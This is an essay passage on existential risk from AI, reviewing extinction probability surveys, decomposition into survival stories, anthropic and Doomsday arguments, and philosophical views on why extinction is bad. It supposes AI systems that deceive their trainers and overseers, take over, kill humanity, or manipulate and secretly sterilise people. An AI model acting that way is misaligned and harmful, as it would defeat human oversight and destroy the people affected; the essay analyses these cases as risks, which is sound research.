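The newer human estimates all date from 2026. The organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed 59 attendees, who were leaders and researchers in AI safety. Kestin and Soares (2026) polled an audience at Harvard in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the latest answers from a standing panel of experts. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports the figure Hubinger gave after Coxon resigned.

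| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Experts and superforecasters in the tournament | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3% (experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI progress leading to extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
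| February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with no cause named | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| March 2026 | 89 people at a Harvard talk | As in 2023, assuming that AI companies go largely unimpeded | Median answer 40–60% before the talk, 60–80% after |
| May–June 2026 | Expert panel | An AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
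| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | AI killing all humans within ten years | More than 10% |
| November 2026 | 241 language models | As in 2023 | Median 10% |

### How far the questions explain the answers

Only the tournament and Hubinger's estimate are about extinction alone. The AI researchers and the safety leaders could also count permanent disempowerment, and the safety leaders could count a nuclear war too, since their question didn't mention AI. One safety leader put extinction itself below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that an AI takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. If all of the safety leaders' 25 per cent referred to AI takeovers, his guess would imply about a 6 per cent chance of extinction.

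The period an estimate covers also matters. A 10 per cent risk that recurred every decade would give a total risk of about 54 per cent by 2100, but the total might be little more than 10 per cent if the danger lay almost entirely in the few years when superintelligence first arrived. Hubinger's figure is compatible with both. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher estimates that are just as hard to compare with his. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years, assuming neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

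Such conditions can matter a great deal. For the same outcome and deadline, the expert panel gave a probability five times higher if AI soon matches or surpasses the best humans than if it remains a capable assistant. An event that killed everyone within five years would count as a catastrophe under the panel's definition, so the panel can't consistently think sudden extinction is more likely than catastrophe. Its figures don't limit the probability of a slow extinction, in which deaths might never reach 10 per cent in any five-year period.

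Even small changes of wording can move the answers. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of its extinction question. The median answer was 5 per cent for the general version, but 10 per cent for the version about humans failing to control AI. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second median should not be higher if both versions measured settled opinions. Different people saw the two versions, so no individual need have contradicted themselves, but respondents apparently had no firm number in mind.

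The choice of average matters too. In 2023 the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. The median was 5 per cent, but a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16 per cent. A newspaper could honestly report either figure as what AI researchers think.

### Who gets asked

Only 15 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey, but the result probably isn't due to worried researchers being keener to reply. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not extinction, and 95 per cent of the people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5 per cent. However, the survey is weaker as expert testimony because many of the experts had hardly considered the subject.

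The summit's respondents, by contrast, had thought about the subject a great deal, but most had chosen to work on it because they already considered the risk serious. The published results also include only people who agreed to share their answers. At Harvard, the audience had come to hear Nate Soares, who co-wrote the study, present the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent before he spoke and 56.9 per cent afterwards. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the topic raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Ten experts are too few to show that knowledge makes people less worried, but an estimate that an hour's event can shift is a weak basis for policy.

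Selection can also push estimates down. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone may decide not to build it, and then won't appear in a survey of people who do. The views of those who do build it may also not be independent. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, quote Zack Korman, the founder of an AI security company, who says that many thinkers still interpret every event through a story they adopted more than a decade ago. If he is right, a hundred worried insiders who learned the argument from one another should count for much less than a hundred independent witnesses, though that wouldn't make the argument wrong.

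Averaging experts' estimates may not help if the experts belong to separate camps, because the average could be a number that almost nobody believes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes one camp that sees AI as a controllable tool and gives low probabilities, and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives high ones.

The forecasters' track records in the tournament offer a partial test of whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for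 experts. This is some reason to doubt the superforecasters' very low figure for extinction, if it depended on AI progressing slowly. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions, and people's accuracy barely correlated with how dangerous they thought AI was. Being surprised by a mathematics result also doesn't show that someone is wrong about whether a capable AI would kill people.

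The language models' answers are the least informative. The middle 90 per cent of them lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than the researchers', but Kauk thinks they probably reflect what humans have written, including the surveys. Models that cost more to use gave somewhat higher figures. That might mean that more capable models estimate the danger more accurately, or only that they were trained on different texts or in different ways.

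### Building an estimate from survival stories

Instead of asking for one number, a forecaster can divide the problem into parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), start from the ways in which humanity might survive. They describe four:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: people ban the research that would make it so powerful.
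- Alignment: extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

On this model, humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The probability of that is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. The paper gives several sets of illustrative numbers, including one for an imaginary "alignment fan", who is most confident in the third story.

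| Survival story | Chance of success if the earlier ones fail | Chance of failure | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Alignment | 50% | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Oversight | 40% | 0.6 | 0.216 |

The alignment fan should therefore put the chance of destruction at 21.6 per cent. If she raises alignment's chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent, the chance of destruction falls to 4.3 per cent, and if she raises it again to 99 per cent, it falls to 0.43 per cent. The second increase is only nine percentage points, but it makes failure, and therefore destruction, ten times less likely. Someone who gives every story a 90 per cent chance of success gets a one in 10,000 chance of destruction, while someone who gives each story 10 per cent gets about 66 per cent, which is 6,561 times as high.

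Cappelen and colleagues nevertheless think the risk is at least about 5 per cent. Suppose the two plateaus together have at most an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent, one would have to be more than 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight would work if extremely powerful AI arrived. They consider this hard to justify. AI is attracting heavy investment and talent, a ban would need the agreement of countries that are racing one another, and competition for resources could bring powerful systems' goals into conflict with ours.

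Cappelen and colleagues' case against oversight depends on small risks adding up over a few thousand years. If oversight had a one in 10,000 chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of such a failure over 3,000 years would be about 26 per cent. They add that dangerous capabilities will sometimes improve faster than the means of controlling them, so even a good system of oversight would have bad periods. But the 26 per cent figure assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. If it halved every century, the total would be only about 2 per cent, however long the period. Cappelen and colleagues reply that developers would use any gain in safety to build more powerful systems, which is plausible for companies in a race but harder to assume for a thousand years.

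The 5 per cent from Cappelen and colleagues covers more than extinction. They also count as destruction a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. Their figure is therefore not comparable with Hubinger's 10 per cent.

### When multiplying misleads

Safety barriers can fail together, so each number must take the earlier failures into account. Suppose the alignment fan based her 40 per cent for oversight on AI systems in general. If alignment has failed because the systems learned to deceive the people training them, they may well deceive their overseers too. If this reduced oversight's chance of success to 10 per cent, the total would rise from 21.6 to 32.4 per cent.

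The opposite mistake is possible when someone multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to disaster, as in Carlsmith's six premises. If each step has a probability of 80 per cent, six steps give 26 per cent and ten give 11 per cent. A writer can make disaster look unlikely by splitting the argument into more steps, unless they raise each step's probability to account for the earlier steps having happened.

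The list of survival stories may also be incomplete. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung describes a future with many powerful AI systems, most of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Humans would survive without overseeing the systems. If such a balance had a 30 per cent chance of saving humanity after the other four stories failed, the alignment fan's total risk would fall from 21.6 to about 15 per cent. Dung concludes that counting survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk, since some may be missing. Counting stories of destruction gives a lower bound for the same reason, so he recommends using both methods.

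Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound and are willing to add Dung's case as a fifth story, but they doubt they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but if the friend stays away, the reason will usually be on it. The comparison is too favourable to their method, because people know from many parties why guests don't come, and nobody has comparable experience of surviving superintelligence. Dung's bounds also have a weakness, since they hold only if the individual probabilities are right. Someone who is too optimistic about alignment can get an "upper bound" that is far too low.

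### Why past survival gives little help

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's long survival to estimate how high the risk of extinction from natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, could be. If the rate of extinction is *r* per year, the chance of surviving for *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were one in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. If it were one in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the real risk is probably lower than that too. Counting from the appearance of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, reduces the second figure to one in 870,000.

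Even a yearly risk of one in 87,000 is only about 0.1 per cent per century. This is less than a third of the superforecasters' estimate for AI alone by 2100, and far below most of the other estimates.

The bound doesn't apply to AI, because it covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen since our ancestors' time. The same formula, applied to general-purpose chatbots, rules out only extremely high risks. Chatbots have been in mass use for about four years, and if they had carried a 44 per cent risk of extinction every year, humanity would still have had a one in ten chance of surviving until now. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so *t* is zero and the formula can't rule out any level of risk from it.

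A further worry about any argument from survival is that people can look back only if their ancestors survived, so they would find an unbroken record however dangerous the past had been. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed for someone to make an observation influence what they observe.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this could distort their bound. They suppose that early humans had to pass a further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could study the record. In their simplest model, this step could happen by chance in any year. If the extinction rate were very high, the few lineages that produced scientists would mostly have done so unusually early, and their scientists would look back on a short history. A 200,000-year history is therefore still evidence of a low rate. Even if the step normally took billions of years,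 the strictest bound would rise only from 6.9 to 8.3 in 100,000 per year.

The correction fails if the step always takes a fixed time. If no species could produce scientists in less than 200,000 years, every scientist's species would have at least that much history, and scientists could infer nothing about the danger from it. The authors think a fixed time is implausible, since biological and cultural change nearly always involves some chance.

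Evidence about extinction from AI is limited by a selection effect, because nobody can observe a world in which AI has already killed everyone. Smaller accidents are better evidence because people survive to record them, but they show how often systems fail rather than how often a failure would kill the whole species.

### The Doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie drew a much more alarming conclusion from humanity's place in time. Their Doomsday argument does not depend on information about AI or any other particular danger.

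Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. One hypothesis is that humanity dies out soon, after 200 billion people have been born in all. Another is that it lasts a long time and the total reaches 200 trillion. After looking at asteroids, wars and AI, someone might give the first hypothesis a 1 per cent chance and the second 99 per cent.

She now considers her own position in the order of births, which is around the 100 billionth. If she can treat herself as a random member of the human race, the chance of having that position is one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion on the second. Her position is therefore 1,000 times as likely if humanity ends soon. By Bayes's theorem, she should multiply the original odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 99 become 1,000 to 99, and the probability that humanity ends soon rises from 1 to 91 per cent.

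The main reply is that she has left out the evidence of her own existence. If 200 trillion people will live rather than 200 billion, there are 1,000 times as many chances for her to be one of them. On this view, her existence favours the long future by 1,000 to 1, and her early position favours the short one by the same amount. The two cancel, so her estimate returns to 1 per cent.

If existing favours hypotheses with more people, as this reply implies, a philosopher could become almost certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe contains a trillion times as many observers as a rival theory predicts. Bostrom thinks this is absurd, but some accept it. Others reject the assumption that a person may treat herself as a random human. They ask why the group should be humans rather than all primates, or all conscious beings including future digital ones, since each choice gives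 a different answer.

Even someone who accepts the Doomsday argument can't use it to find out how dangerous AI is. It adjusts probabilities that must first come from elsewhere, and it raises the probability of every cause of an early end to humanity, not AI in particular. It might not even predict a disaster. If the argument doesn't count digital minds, human births could end early because digital minds had peacefully succeeded people.

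### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Abbass, who called percentage forecasts of doom unscientific, is right that they don't come from observed frequencies or a tested model. No one will ever be able to score them properly either, because no human would be left to do so if extinction occurred.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, thinks the risk needs to be better defined before anyone estimates its probability. A risk analyst would normally specify a hazard, what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is. Benthall argues that "AI" is too vague to be a hazard, and that it is unclear what would count as "similarly bad" to extinction. If the fear is that AI will help someone make a virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and epidemiologists should assess its danger. This is a good reason to estimate each route to extinction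 separately. It is less persuasive against the worry that a superintelligence would choose among many routes, because it might switch to another if one were closed.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that experts dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers that go into them. These disputes make the analyses hard to use for setting risk thresholds or choosing between safety measures.

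Defenders of the estimates reply that governments have to decide anyway. AI Impacts describes policy decisions as implicit bets on guesses about the future, and prefers the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guess of the official in charge. It also says that its figures are rough and that people should not act on the exact numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials when they warned against the launch. It argues that there is no alternative to rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

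A government that says nobody can know the risk of extinction from AI can still imply an estimate through its spending decisions. Suppose it rejects a 10-billion-dollar programme that would reduce the risk by a tenth. If it values each life at a million dollars and counts only the eight billion people now alive, the programme is worth its cost at any risk above one in 80,000. A government that accepts all this and still calls the programme too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

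The reasoning has limits, even leaving aside the dispute over tiny probabilities of enormous losses. The government may reject the programme because it doubts that it would work, and its decision would then be little evidence of how likely it thinks extinction is. The decision also shows, at most, whether the government puts the risk above or below a threshold. A minister who can say only that the risk lies between 0.1 and 20 per cent would have reason to approve this programme, because even the bottom of her range is 80 times the threshold. But if a long worldwide ban on advanced AI were worthwhile only when the risk exceeded 5 per cent, she could not determine from her range or the surveys whether to support it.

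## The harm to the people who would die

Extinction would be very bad even leaving aside future generations, because more than eight billion people would die against their will. The Second World War killed roughly 80 million people, so an AI that killed everyone would kill about a hundred times as many.

On equivalence views, nothing beyond such deaths and suffering makes extinction bad. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) describes one such view, on which extinction in itself makes things neither better nor worse, and what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. People who hold this view can still care a great deal about those who will be alive in 2150. If a company buries poison that will leak that year, it harms whoever drinks the water. But on this view, if nobody is alive by then, no one has been deprived of anything.

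### Happy people and making people happy

The philosopher Jan Narveson gave an early argument for this view. Critics had objected that utilitarianism would oblige people to have as many happy children as possible. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), Narveson replies that utilitarianism requires us to make people as happy as possible if they exist, but doesn't require us to create more of them.

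Narveson imagines a king who announces that the happiness of his subjects, the Fervians, is about to rise, because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the country. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be any happier. Narveson thinks a happy child raises the average in the same way, without making anyone happier. If 100 people each have a happiness of 1 and a child is born with a happiness of 2, the average rises to about 1.01, but the original 100 are exactly as happy as before. The child isn't happier than before either, because the child didn't exist before.

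Narveson does think people have a duty not to have a child who they know will be miserable. On his view, people can break a duty to prevent misery only if someone suffers, and having the child creates that person. By contrast, a couple who have no children have no child whom they have failed to make happy. He concludes that a universe with people in it would not, as such, be morally better than one without, and that preferring the populated one is a matter of taste.

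Narveson's argument succeeds against critics who think that every utilitarian must favour larger populations. It is less effective against the total view, on which the aim is to produce as much happiness as possible. An empty universe falls short of that aim, and his point about how people break duties assumes that all duties are owed to particular people, which the total view denies.

Even on Narveson's view, having children could become a duty if the existing population would suffer without them. He thought such situations extremely rare, but the last generation might be in one, because it would grow old with nobody younger to run the hospitals. Narveson (1983) later described the survival of the species as a collective human interest rather than a moral requirement.

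Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, considers whether it matters when humanity dies out. Humanity can't last forever, since the stars will eventually go out, so some generation has to be the last and see its projects cut short. Handfield, in *A good exit*, quotes Lenman as saying that, impersonally, "it makes no very obvious difference" when this happens. It matters a great deal to the last generation, though, and Lenman compares their dismay to that of a couple who planned to have children and then discover that they can't. Cholbi disagrees that extinction is bad only from a particular generation's standpoint, and argues that people who view the future impersonally have at least as much reason to hope humanity continues.

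Handfield gives a reason to delay extinction that Lenman's argument does not rule out. If extinction comes a generation later, the people who would have been last are better off. The new last generation is no worse off, because without the delay its members would never have existed. So postponing extinction always benefits someone and, unless later lives are terrible, harms nobody.

Lenman's point that some generation must be the last also has limited force against a violent end, because the last generation doesn't have to be killed. If an AI killed eight billion people in 2040, and humanity would otherwise have dwindled peacefully over many thousands of years, preventing the attack would avoid nearly all of those early deaths rather than postpone them to a later generation.

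### Who could reasonably object

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017) reaches a similar conclusion without utilitarianism. She uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected on behalf of an individual whom the principle would affect. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong.

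The first reason is that extinction would prevent millions of people from being born. Finneron-Burns rejects it because a person who never exists has no standpoint from which to object and no life that goes worse. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that merely possible people may have a claim to exist. If they do, they would have such claims against every couple who use contraception, so a defender of these claims has to explain why a couple may ignore them if they are strong enough to make extinction wrong. One answer is that the couple's own interests normally outweigh them, but that might also be true if everyone decided not to have children.

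The second reason is that rational life and civilisation would disappear. This too fails as a contractualist objection, because the loss is to the universe rather than to anybody in it. A composer could complain that the end of music would ruin her life's work, but her objection would be to what extinction does to her. Scanlon's theory covers only what people owe one another, so a reader could accept that the end of civilisation wrongs nobody and still think it a terrible loss.

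Finneron-Burns accepts the other two reasons. Extinction could cause existing people pain or early death, and it could cause them psychological trauma, such as grief, dread or the misery of being unable to have children they want. Anyone facing these harms could reasonably reject a principle that let others impose them. She concludes that extinction would not be wrong if it imposed no such harm on anybody against their will.

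Contractualism is less good at explaining how much worse extinction would be than a smaller massacre. Scanlon compares objections one person at a time and doesn't add them together, so the eight billionth victim has the same complaint as the first. He does hold that a rescuer choosing between groups facing equally serious harms should save the larger group. This favours saving eight billion people over saving one, but it doesn't provide a scale on which losing the eight billion would be eight billion times as bad as losing the one. Narveson's view, which counts changes in people's happiness, can provide such a scale more easily.

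### Three ways an AI could end humanity

Suppose an AI uses drones and pathogens to kill everyone within a few weeks. Equivalence theorists would condemn this as firmly as anyone. The victims lose the rest of their lives, many die in pain or terror, and some watch their children die first. The attack would violate Narveson's duty not to inflict misery, and every person on Earth could reject a principle that permitted it.

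A post on the BMJ's medical ethics blog argues that a gradual extinction would be worse than a rapid one, because more people would suffer for longer. Whether it would be worse depends on what the extra time is like. People might reasonably prefer living 29 tolerable years and starving in the 30th to dying next week.

Now suppose that the AI kills everyone painlessly in the same instant, without warning. Nobody is afraid, and nobody is left to grieve. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and when it comes we no longer exist. If he was right, this extinction would harm nobody, and an equivalence theorist who agreed with him would have no harm to cite.

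Most philosophers reply that death is bad because of what it takes away. In Handfield's version, a death is a net harm if the person would otherwise have enjoyed enough benefits, whether or not they are there to notice the loss. A woman of 30 who would have had 50 more good years loses those years even if she dies in her sleep.

When everyone dies together, the harm to this woman depends on how her life would have gone if the AI had never attacked, in which case she would have had her 50 years among other people. Comparing her death with a world in which the AI spared only her could lead to the absurd conclusion that it did her no harm, because alone in a world of corpses she might have been better off dead.

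Because Epicurus's view counts only harms that people feel, it also has the strange consequence that instantly killing everyone would be less bad than instantly killing half of humanity. If the AI killed half, four billion survivors would grieve, and many would suffer as hospitals and food supplies failed. If it killed everyone, no one would be left to suffer. The deprivation account avoids this result, since killing everyone takes good years from twice as many people.

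Equivalence theorists can accept the deprivation account and still deny that the unborn lose anything. The woman's death is bad for her because her life could have been longer, but someone who is never conceived has no life to shorten. *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter*, a post on the blog philosophersbeard, adds that disaster films mislead people by concentrating on the process of dying out. It argues that individuals care about their children and countries, and have no separate interest in whether the species persists.

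In the third case, an AI persuades everyone, by honest argument, not to have children. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, estimates that humanity would then take 110 to 120 years to die out, because that is the longest anyone now alive might live. Nobody dies early, and nobody has to give up children they still want. If robots look after the last old people, even Narveson's exception doesn't apply. Equivalence theorists should say that this extinction would be neither bad nor wrong, and readers who can't believe this have a reason to doubt the equivalence view.

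The verdict holds only if the choice is free, and an AI could undermine that freedom in many ways. It could lie about how bad future lives would be, or hide the arguments on the other side. It could learn what each person fears most and use that fear to wear down their resistance. If it controlled wages and housing, it could make children unaffordable and then claim that people preferred not to have them. A useful test is whether people would stand by their decision after learning how and why the AI had influenced them, and whether they could still change their minds while young enough to have children.

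If one person in a thousand refused to stop having children, those eight million people could keep humanity from dying out. Extinction by free choice therefore requires nearly everyone, in every country and religion, to choose to stop and keep to that choice for decades. People so rarely agree on this scale that if they did so after an AI had argued for extinction, their agreement would itself be evidence of manipulation.

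An AI that secretly sterilised everyone would also cause humanity to die out over the same period. It would not shorten anyone's life, but equivalence theorists could still condemn the sterilisation because it would take away the choice to have children, which matters enormously to many people, and force everyone to live knowing that humanity was ending.

### Knowing that the end is coming

That knowledge might be a serious harm in its own right. In difficult times people comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world, and the last generation could not say that. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has done the most to work out what else they would lose. In *The Afterlife* (2012), whose title refers to the survival of other people after one's own death, he asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after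 they die.

Scheffler expects that most people would feel "profound dismay" at the collision, although they would not live to experience it. Few would begin by adding up the joys and sufferings it would prevent. Some of the dismay is easy to explain, since their children and friends would die in the disaster. He therefore also considers a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile, so the people now alive can live out their natural lives but no new ones will be born. He still predicts widespread apathy and despair.

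Scheffler's explanation is that people's projects depend on later generations more than they realise. A cure for cancer may be decades away, and most of the patients it would help have not yet been born. If humanity is about to end, researchers have less chance of finding a cure and fewer people to treat with it. The same is true of much political reform and environmental protection. Timmerman explains in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* that Scheffler extends the point to work with a present audience. A playwright might lose heart if her tradition were about to end, partly because people want what they value to last. Scheffler even suggests that food, sex and music would lose some of their appeal.

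Trisel thinks this kind of claim is greatly exaggerated. People graduate, marry, travel and care for patients without needing anyone to be alive in a thousand years. Some want to influence readers for millennia, but he compares this to wanting to jump to the moon and thinks they would do better to choose another goal.

Timmerman objects that Scheffler describes how people would react, which may differ from how they should. He imagines an artist carving an ice sculpture for guests to enjoy for a single evening. It will melt by dawn, and nobody will photograph or discuss it afterwards. If she learns halfway through that humanity is infertile, the guests will enjoy the sculpture just as much, so Timmerman sees no reason for her to think it less worthwhile. He accepts that cancer research would lose much of its point, but argues that people could make up for such losses by turning to other meaningful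 projects, such as relieving the pain of existing patients. In the infertility case, a cancer researcher might not even need to switch, because today's children could still benefit from a cure found in 30 years.

These objections weaken the claim that life would lose its value more than they weaken the claim that the last generation would suffer. An equivalence theorist counts despair as a harm whether or not it is justified.

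The novel is weak evidence of how much despair there would be. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, points out that society in the book breaks down partly because people hoard goods, knowing that nobody younger will look after them in old age. In the film version, the fighting goes on even after a child is born.

Scheffler also draws a bolder conclusion, that the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival. He argues that nobody treats the fact that everyone now alive will die as a catastrophe, but people would treat universal infertility as one. Hiller shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a hiker crosses a desert with apples and oranges but no water. Losing the apples is a nuisance if she still has the oranges, but losing the oranges afterwards is fatal. This doesn't mean she needs oranges more, since if she had lost them first, the apples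 would have seemed more important. In the infertility case, people already know that they will die, and they lose their successors as well. To compare the two losses, we would have to ask whether people would give up future generations for much longer lives of their own, and Hiller thinks there are reasons to expect that they would.

Reviewing *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review, the philosopher Mark Johnston likens Scheffler's position to a Ponzi scheme. If the value of each generation's activities depended on the value of the next generation's, the last generation's activities would be worthless, and so would those of every earlier generation back to ours. Handfield answers that a project needs to continue only for a substantial, finite time after one's death. On that version, the activities of most generations in history keep their value, and the loss falls on people living near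 the end.

How much of this harm an AI disaster would cause depends on how much warning people get. A surprise attack would cause almost none, whereas a sterilised population would live with it for a century. People who already expect AI to kill them suffer some of it now, even if they turn out to be wrong.

### What the equivalence view implies for priorities

Equivalence theorists can therefore rank extinction by AI among the worst events that could happen. If they simply count deaths, they should regard a 1 per cent chance of it as equivalent to 80 million certain deaths. They do not need to estimate how many people might live in the far future or decide whether digital minds count.

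But extinction gets no special weight on this view, so preventing it has to compete with other ways of saving lives. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million people in expectation. If the same money could certainly save ten million from malaria, an equivalence theorist who counts lives equally should spend it on malaria.

The difference is greatest for measures that would save only a few people. Suppose a government could build a refuge in which 4,000 people would survive an attack that killed everyone else. For the same sum, it could buy protective equipment that would save 100 million people in a lesser but equally likely disaster. For someone who counts only the people at risk, the equipment is 25,000 times as valuable. A further-loss theorist might choose the refuge, because its 4,000 occupants could have descendants.

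## What is lost if no one comes after us

Someone who chooses the refuge for 4,000 people over equipment that would save 100 million must think that more is at stake than the lives of people now alive. Parfit (1984) made the best-known case for this view at the end of *Reasons and Persons*. He compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expects most people to think that the greater difference is between peace and the 99 per cent war, since that war would cause nearly all the deaths. He believes that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

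His reason is how much time humanity may have left. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only about 5,000 years old, counting from the first cities. If the billion years were compressed into a day, those 5,000 would last less than half a second. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, adds that billions of people will die, many of them horribly and early, even if humanity doesn't go extinct. The difference seems to be that if humanity survives, other people will outlive them.

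Parfit says that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of happiness, and a war that killed everyone would prevent nearly all the happiness there could ever be. The other group values the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world much more than the sum of happiness, and expects the highest achievements in these areas to come in future centuries.

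Both groups have to assume that the future would be long and, on the whole, good, which some philosophers deny. They also have to assume that the absence of happiness or achievement can be a loss when nobody is left to miss it. Finally, they have to assume that the survivors of the 99 per cent war could recover, and Parfit doesn't argue for this.

Which gap is larger depends on the survivors' chance of recovery. Let *F* be the value of the future that peace would bring, and *p* the chance that the survivors regain it. If *F* is vastly greater than the value of the lives of people now alive, the gap between peace and the 99 per cent war is roughly (1 − *p*)*F*, and the gap between the two wars is roughly *pF*. With a 90 per cent chance of recovery, the gap between the wars is nine times the gap between peace and the 99 per cent war. With a 50 per cent chance, the gaps are equal. With a 10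 per cent chance, the majority is right that the larger gap is between peace and the 99 per cent war, but mainly because that war would probably ruin the future, not because of the number of dead.

### How many people there might be

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983), who helped alert the public to nuclear winter, estimated how many future people would never live if humanity went extinct. He assumed that the population would stay at about five billion, that people would live for about 100 years, and that humanity would otherwise last ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. That allows for 100,000 successive lifetimes, and so about 500 trillion people. Sagan concluded that the stakes were a million times greater in a war that caused extinction than in one that killed hundreds of millions.

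Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, makes several estimates of the number of future lives. The most cautious is about 100 trillion, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 11 billion lives per century. Newberry thinks humanity could expect to last roughly that long if it faced only natural dangers. People might destroy themselves much sooner, but they might also learn to control the dangers and last hundreds of millions of years longer. He thinks the second possibility outweighs the first, since an early disaster can take at most a million years off the estimate.

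The totals are much larger if people settle in space. The Sun's power output is about two billion times what sustains life on Earth. Newberry multiplies the Earth's 11 billion lives per century by that factor and gets about 20 quintillion lives per century, or around 10^27 over 2.5 billion years. Bostrom has published even larger figures for all of the universe that humans could reach. The largest includes digital people, whose minds would run on computers.

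| Who made the estimate | Where people live | Lives per century | How long humanity lasts | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newberry | Earth | 11 billion | 1 million years | 10^14 |
| Sagan | Earth | 5 billion | 10 million years | 5 × 10^14 |
| Bostrom | Earth | 1 billion | 1 billion years | 10^16 |
| Newberry | Solar System | 20 quintillion | 2.5 billion years | about 10^27 |
| Bostrom | Reachable universe, biological people only | 1 billion per star system | Until physical limits | at least 10^35 |
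| Bostrom | Reachable universe, with digital people | Not comparable | Until physical limits | at least 10^58 |

Bostrom's figures are for how many people could live, which is very different from how many we should expect. Newberry weights each scenario by its probability and gets an expected total of about 10^30 lives. He calls this result robust because someone extremely pessimistic about settling space would still expect about 10^28. But it is robust only because the scenarios are so large. Even if settling the Solar System had a one in a million chance of success, it would contribute 10^21 expected lives, ten million times as many as the Earth alone. The large totals therefore come almost entirely from futures we have very little evidence about.

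Newberry also assumes that a "human-life-equivalent" will still be a meaningful moral unit over billions of years. Someone who rejects all of this can count only future lives on Earth and still agree with Parfit. Suppose that the survivors of the 99 per cent war were certain to recover, and that each future life prevented counted as much as a death. With 100 trillion lives to come, the gap between that war and one that killed everyone would be more than 12,000 times the gap between peace and the 99 per cent war.

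### Whether lives that never begin can be a loss

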